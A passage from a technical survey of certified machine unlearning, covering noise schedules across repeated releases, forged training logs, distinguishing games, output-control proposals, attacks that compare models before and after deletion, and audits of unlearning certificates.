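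Alternatively, the provider can use a random walk, keeping the noise from the previous release and adding a little more. An attacker who has seen the earlier models gains new evidence only from the change in the residual, which is at most about a·t² − a·(t − 1)², or roughly 2at. These changes add up to aM². If the provider makes the variance of each addition proportional to the corresponding change, the final release has a total variance of a²M⁴/μ², the same as for a single release. Earlier releases have less variance, and at M = 100 the first model has a ten-thousandth of the last one's.

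The guarantee also holds if people choose their deletion requests after seeing earlier models, because the bounds cover every set of up to M deletions at once. The bounds can fail for some training sets, but the probability of drawing one goes to zero as the dataset grows. Kuang and Xia show that no other Gaussian noise does noticeably better than the random walk for large datasets, if the covariance is fixed in advance and the proof can use only these bounds.

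A refined version computes tighter bounds from the gradients and Hessians of the deleted records, which lowers the noise further. The noise level then depends on the forget set, as in per-instance unlearning, and the reference procedure uses the same rule to set its noise.

In simulations, they trained logistic regressions with four weights on 1,000 to 128,000 records, with μ = 1 and 100 repetitions for each size. They measured how far the released models were from exact retraining in weights, scores and loss on new data, and took the worst release in each series. With a cap of √n/2 deletions, all methods improved as n grew. The random walk had lower errors than fresh noise, and its refined version had the lowest. The ranking was the same when each deletion depended on the model released before it.

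A higher cap separated the methods more clearly. The theory guarantees that the errors vanish for large n if M grows more slowly than n^(4/5) with fresh noise, and more slowly than n with the random walk. A cap of 0.05·n^0.9 grows at a rate between these two limits, allowing 46 deletions from 2,000 records and 1,974 from 128,000. Over that range, the errors rose overall with fresh noise and fell with the random walk.

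The real-data test used 30,000 credit-card client records, including some clients who had defaulted. Kuang and Xia trained on 24,000 of them, using five predictors such as credit limit and latest repayment status, then deleted 16 training records one at a time. The random walk again had lower errors than fresh noise on all three measures, and the refined version had the lowest. The formulas above give a variance ratio of only about 3.7 for M = 16, and the advantage would grow with more deletions.

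These models have four and six weights, and the theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grows. Extending the bounds to high dimensions is still an open problem. Such small models are quick to retrain, so the tests are better evidence about noise than about saved computation.

The random walk has another drawback. Successive releases share most of their noise, so subtracting one from the next cancels the shared noise and shows the effect of the latest deletion more clearly than fresh noise would. This is not a leak under the certificate's definition, because exact retraining with the same noise would show that effect too.

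## The dispute over indistinguishability as the goal

The goal of every certificate described so far is near-indistinguishability from a reference based on retraining. Critics object that nobody can verify this from the finished model, and that a model can meet the standard and still produce the output someone wanted removed. The standard also covers only the new model, and an attacker may have kept the old one.

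### Why a finished model cannot prove deletion

Suppose Rick wants proof that a provider has deleted his record. The provider could show him a training log, which lists the batch of records used in each step and the resulting weights. A verifier repeats each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between computers. If Rick's record is in none of the batches, the model seems not to depend on it.

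Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can fake such a log without changing the model. A training step depends on its batch only through the average gradient, and different batches can have the same average. For the salary loss, the gradient is the weight minus the batch's average salary. A batch with Rick on $630,000 and a colleague on $470,000 therefore produces the same step as a batch with two colleagues on $540,000 and $560,000. The provider can replace every batch in the log that contains Rick and keep all the weights, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. They proved that forgeries exist for the usual way of training networks on small batches. In practice, they drew many alternative batches and kept the one whose step was closest to the original.

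The same weights can thus come from training with or without Rick's data, so inspecting them can't show whether the provider deleted it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the algorithm, not the model. A provider can claim only that it ran a suitable algorithm, and an outside auditor has to check this. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which lets one party prove to another that it ran a given program. Certified methods need this check too, because their proofs of unlearning cover only the certified algorithm, and a dishonest provider could run a different one.

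A definition of unlearning that requires only that the final weights could have come from retraining is inadequate, because an unchanged model can meet it. Certified unlearning is already a condition on the algorithm, since it compares the probabilities of all possible outputs under unlearning and retraining. Leaving the model unchanged satisfies that condition only if the original training was noisy enough to hide the record to be deleted.

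Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, replied that data suitable for forging are extremely rare. They measured the set of records whose gradient matches that of the deleted record within a tolerance. For linear regression with d inputs and a small tolerance, their bound on the share of space this set occupies scales as the tolerance to the power d. With ten inputs, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the bound ten billion times smaller. For smooth losses in general, they proved that the bound shrinks in a similar way but more slowly. A record drawn at random from an ordinary distribution is therefore very unlikely to be suitable for forging.

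But a forger can construct records instead of drawing them at random. In linear regression without an intercept, the gradient for an input x with target y is (x·w − y)x. If the model predicts 3 and the target is 1, the gradient is 2x. For a made-up record with input 2x and target 5, the model predicts 6, so the error is 1 and the gradient is again 2x. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that forgers can construct such records, but expect an auditor to detect them with statistical tests because they look unlike real data. They also cite earlier work in which small rounding errors grew during training and made exact forgery unrealistic.

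The reply is a good answer to Thudi and colleagues' random search, provided the verifier sets a strict tolerance. But it helps only an auditor who can examine the training data, so someone who sees just the final model still has no proof.

### Distinguishing tests instead of attack scores

Many papers judge unlearning by how well a membership attack works on the forget set, and treat a lower attack score as better. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, argue that the score should instead match that of a model retrained without the forget set, because a method that pushes the score lower makes its output easy to recognise.

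The standard called computational unlearning tests a method with a game borrowed from cryptography. The attacker chooses a dataset, receives a model trained on it, and then chooses the forget set. The provider makes one model by unlearning and another by retraining, and presents the two in random order. A method passes only if no efficient attacker can identify the unlearned model with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The attacker can read the models' weights in one version of the game but can only query the models in the other.

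Brimhall and colleagues played this game with ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, testing three unlearning methods without guarantees and Zhang and colleagues' damped Newton step. One of their attacks compared membership scores. The other measured how far each candidate's outputs on slightly altered forgotten images had moved from the original model's. The outputs of unlearned models had usually moved much less than those of retrained ones. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class. With 1,000 random deletions, the second attack identified the models unlearned with the Newton step in every trial, at noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1 per weight.

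These results are strong evidence of incomplete unlearning, but they don't contradict the certificate, because the ε that Zhang and colleagues' noise supports is too large to rule out any attack. The game is also much stricter than certified removal, since an attacker who sees both models could succeed up to 73% of the time under a guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0.

The attacker in this game also has the original model. Guo and colleagues draw their random term before training, so anyone with the original model and the data can repeat the Newton step and recognise the result. The attacker can therefore win even when their certificate is valid. Brimhall and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic unlearning algorithm can pass if training is random. (They count Zhang and colleagues' method as deterministic, although it adds noise when it unlearns.) They accept that a sufficiently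 tight certificate may be enough when the attacker lacks the original model.

They also rule out the shortcut of keeping the model and adding differentially private noise to its answers. The attacker may choose the whole dataset as the forget set, so the unchanged model would have to be indistinguishable from an untrained one, which would make it useless. The proof does not extend to models trained with differential privacy.

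### The case for controlling outputs

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, reject indistinguishability as the main goal. They argue that users care about a model's output, and that matching a retrained model does not control that output.

Part of their case is that small differences in weights can change behaviour a great deal. When they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five pretrained image networks, moving each weight vector by at most 2% of its length, accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. Networks with very different weights can also give the same answers.

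This is a good argument against using closeness in weights as the goal, but a certificate with a small ε guarantees indistinguishability instead. Anyone who reads the weights can tell two fixed networks apart, even if they differ by only 2%. Once noise has made two distributions of weights indistinguishable, the outputs and the accuracy are indistinguishable too, because later computation cannot weaken the guarantee.

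Alkhatib and colleagues also show that a network unlearned with Koloskova and colleagues' gradient clipping relied on different parts of a forgotten image than a retrained network did. A difference between one pair of networks is weak evidence of a difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained networks, because two retrained networks could also differ in this way.

The certificate does not guarantee accuracy, because the reference can be a noisy model too. When Heinzler and colleagues used worst-case noise with a weak penalty, the certificate held even though the classifier was close to random guessing, because the reference was equally bad. Alkhatib and colleagues' sign-flipping test illustrates why a provider can't assume that a model still works just because the noise was small compared with its weights.

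Their most serious objection is that a perfectly retrained model may still produce the unwanted output. They cite an image generator that drew SpongeBob SquarePants on request despite being trained on openly licensed pictures, and a language model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could infer much about the stories from sources such as Wikipedia. Retraining can't prevent such outputs, so a certificate based on it can't rule them out. The same problem affects privacy. As *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) points out, using retraining as a privacy target assumes that the deleted and retained records share little information. If Rick's record is deleted but a colleague's record mentions his salary, a retrained model can still reveal it.

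As an alternative, Alkhatib and colleagues propose limits on outputs. The provider chooses a function that grades each output, for example by how much private information it contains, and a threshold above which the output is admissible. The unlearned model then has to satisfy

Pr[output is admissible] ≥ 1 − α on data like the retain set

Pr[output is not admissible] ≥ β on data like the forget set

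These conditions do not involve a retrained model, and anyone with suitable test examples can check them. For example, a provider can certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of prompts of some kind draw out private information by testing 299 random prompts of that kind and finding no leaks. A model that leaked more often would pass this test with probability below 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%.

One alternative definition of unlearning uses conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. For example, the provider scores how badly the model fits the true labels of 99 held-out records and takes the 95th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new record from the same source, the set of all labels that score no worse than the cut-off contains the true label at least 95% of the time. The model has unlearned if its sets still contain the true labels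 of retained data but often miss those of forgotten data. Retraining does not achieve this. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, but the sets contained their true labels almost as often as before.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on why someone wants the data removed. A high failure rate on the forget set is the right goal for copyrighted characters or dangerous instructions, but it could harm a person who wants to hide that they were in the data. In Golatkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the retrained model still classified about four in five forgotten images correctly, so a model that failed on 90% of them would single them out. Alkhatib and colleagues recognise that a fixed response to every forgotten input would reveal which inputs had been forgotten, and suggest controlling the success of membership attacks as a separate risk.

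The limits also hold only for inputs like those in the test, so an attacker who searches for prompts that cause leaks can exceed the certified rate. Alkhatib and colleagues call this problem substantive but manageable with statistical methods for shifted data. They also concede that data-protection law mainly concerns the processing of data, not a model's outputs. They therefore want separate work on preventing attackers from recovering training records from the weights, which is the problem indistinguishability addresses.

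### Comparing the models before and after a deletion

Exact retraining exposed Rick's salary to readers who had kept the old average. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of why conditions on each release separately can't prevent this. An algorithm ignores its data and publishes a random string of bits, such as 0110. When someone deletes the record 1011, the algorithm flips the published bits wherever the record has a 1, and publishes 1101. Each release is a uniformly random string on its own, so the second has exactly the distribution that retraining would give, and ε is 0. But anyone who has both releases can recover the deleted record by checking which bits changed.

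The usual certificate covers only the new model, so its noise only has to hide the residual. An attacker with both models can look for the whole shift that the deletion caused. In the earlier example with 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, one deletion could move the minimum by 0.01, and a Newton step reduced the bound on the residual to 0.0005. Hiding 0.0005 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise of about 0.0024 per weight. If the provider released the original model without noise, the full shift of 0.01 is about four times the noise, and an attacker who knows which shift to expect from Rick's deletion could easily detect it. A more accurate update makes the shift easier to detect, because a smaller residual needs less noise.

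Language models have the same weakness. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), attackers who can query the model from before and after unlearning can reconstruct deleted text from the differences in likelihood, and access to both sets of weights exposes more. Sometimes attackers need only the new model, if it answers questions about the deleted text with a stock refusal or assigns the text an abnormally low probability. Auditing and privacy therefore conflict. A difference large enough to prove deletion to an auditor can also reveal to a user that the text was in the training data. The paper proposes building the difference into the weights and masking it in the answers that outsiders see.

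A provider can avoid the comparison by leaving a differentially private model unchanged, since there is then no second model to compare. Cohen and colleagues survey stricter definitions. One requires everything that other people see to look as if the deleted person had never contributed. This prevents comparison attacks but also forbids publishing an exact sum or running a public noticeboard from which users can remove their messages.

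### Risks to the people who stay

One person's deletion can also expose someone else. Suppose five salaries are 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600, in thousands of dollars, and a company publishes the median, 500. Alice, who earns 600, requests deletion. If the company takes the lower of the two middle values when there is an even number of salaries, the new median is 450, which is the salary of a colleague who did not request deletion.

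An exact median reveals somebody's salary even without deletions, so one could blame the statistic rather than the deletions for the leak. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed tasks that differential privacy can handle safely until deletions begin. In one of them, each record is a whole number from 1 to n, and the algorithm reports roughly how many of these n numbers have a count that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. Adding or removing one record changes the answer by at most 1, so a little noise protects everyone before any deletions.

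Suppose an attacker has contributed 30 copies of each number, and other people's secret data contain some of the numbers once. To learn about a group of numbers, the attacker deletes two copies of each, leaving 28, which has remainder 1. If the secret data also contain a number, its count is 29 and its remainder is 2. The attacker can therefore use the new answer to estimate how many numbers in the group are in the secret data. Deleting a third copy of each resets the counts for the next question. With enough such questions, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of the secret data, unless the noise in each answer is very large.

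This attack needs many planted records. In a more elaborate task, Cohen and colleagues reduced the number required to any that grows with the size of the dataset, however slowly. The attack works against every algorithm that solves the task accurately after each deletion, including perfect retraining. Definitions that retraining satisfies, such as those of Guo, Sekhari, Gupta and their colleagues, therefore can't rule it out. The tasks are artificial, so the theorem does not show that ordinary classifiers leak this badly.

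There is some evidence of a milder effect in practice. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms and found that membership attacks on retained records were more accurate after unlearning than before. An attack that used both the original and unlearned models improved on an earlier attack by up to 12%.

The underlying reason, according to *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), is that retraining determines the outputs but does not limit what they reveal, which a privacy definition has to do. Newer methods can widen this gap between matching retraining and protecting privacy. Heinzler and colleagues point out that their noise depends on the retained records, so the certificate does not necessarily protect those records. They want papers to state whether unlearning is meant only to match retraining or also to protect people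 from comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects people whose records remain in the dataset. An algorithm is undeleted-safe if someone who knows only the first release and the values of the deleted records could simulate all the later releases. Publishing a company's exact average salary meets this definition if the number of employees is public. Anyone who knows the old average and the deleted salary can calculate the new average, so the update reveals nothing more about the remaining employees. Publishing the exact median does not meet the definition, because the old median and the deleted salary do not determine the new median.

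The definition deliberately leaves the deleted person unprotected, which can greatly reduce the noise needed. For example, a provider can publish a sum with differentially private noise once and then subtract each deleted value exactly. The remaining people are still protected, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. Protecting the deleted people too would make the error grow at least logarithmically.

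### Auditing the certificates

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership attacks to test certificates. An attack can prove that ε is at least some value, but not that it is small. The auditor sets aside a pool of records and divides it into batches. In each run, the algorithm trains on a fixed retain set plus a random half of the batches, then unlearns that half. The auditor sees the resulting model, the starting weights and the order of the data, and guesses which batches were in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the guesses are no better than chance.

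This test doesn't require a retrained model, and it works for any reference the provider chooses. All the runs share a retain set, so with δ = 0 every unlearned model must be within ε of the same reference, and any two must be within 2ε of each other. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six batches. If the auditor names the right three in 90% of runs, 2ε must be at least ln(19 × 0.9/0.1), or about 5.1, so ε is at least about 2.6, before allowing for sampling error.

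On CIFAR-100, the audit produced lower bounds on ε of about 80 for two methods without certificates, fine-tuning on the retain set and training to increase the loss on the forget set. The bound for Zhang and colleagues' Newton method was higher, at 142.5. After that update, the network classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 51% of new ones. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the certificate's failure to the non-convex loss. But Zhang and colleagues' proof does not require convexity, and the noise in their experiments was enough to guarantee only a very large ε. The audit therefore rules out a small ε for this method in the tested setting but does not contradict the theorem.

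The lower bound on ε for Koloskova and colleagues' model clipping was close to zero at every setting, including one with a certified ε of 100,000. Either the certified ε is far above the true value or the attack is too weak to detect the leak. The bounds for Rewind-to-Delete were also small.

These numbers overstate the contrast between the two groups, because the audits differed in the highest bound they could give. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 single-record batches for the methods without certificates and for the Newton method, but six batches of 750 for the certified ones, where single records left too little trace. With six batches and the 100 runs used for model clipping, even perfect guessing would have given a bound of only about 3.2.

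The audit was more informative for Sekhari and colleagues' Newton step on a convex loss with one weight. The best lower bound on ε was 0.39 for a certified ε of 1, and 2.5 for a certified ε of 10. In each case, the true ε is between the lower bound and the certified value.

Such an audit tests an algorithm on data the auditor controls, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. It can't show that a provider ran the same algorithm when Rick asked for deletion. Proving that would still require a supervised run or a verifiable computation.
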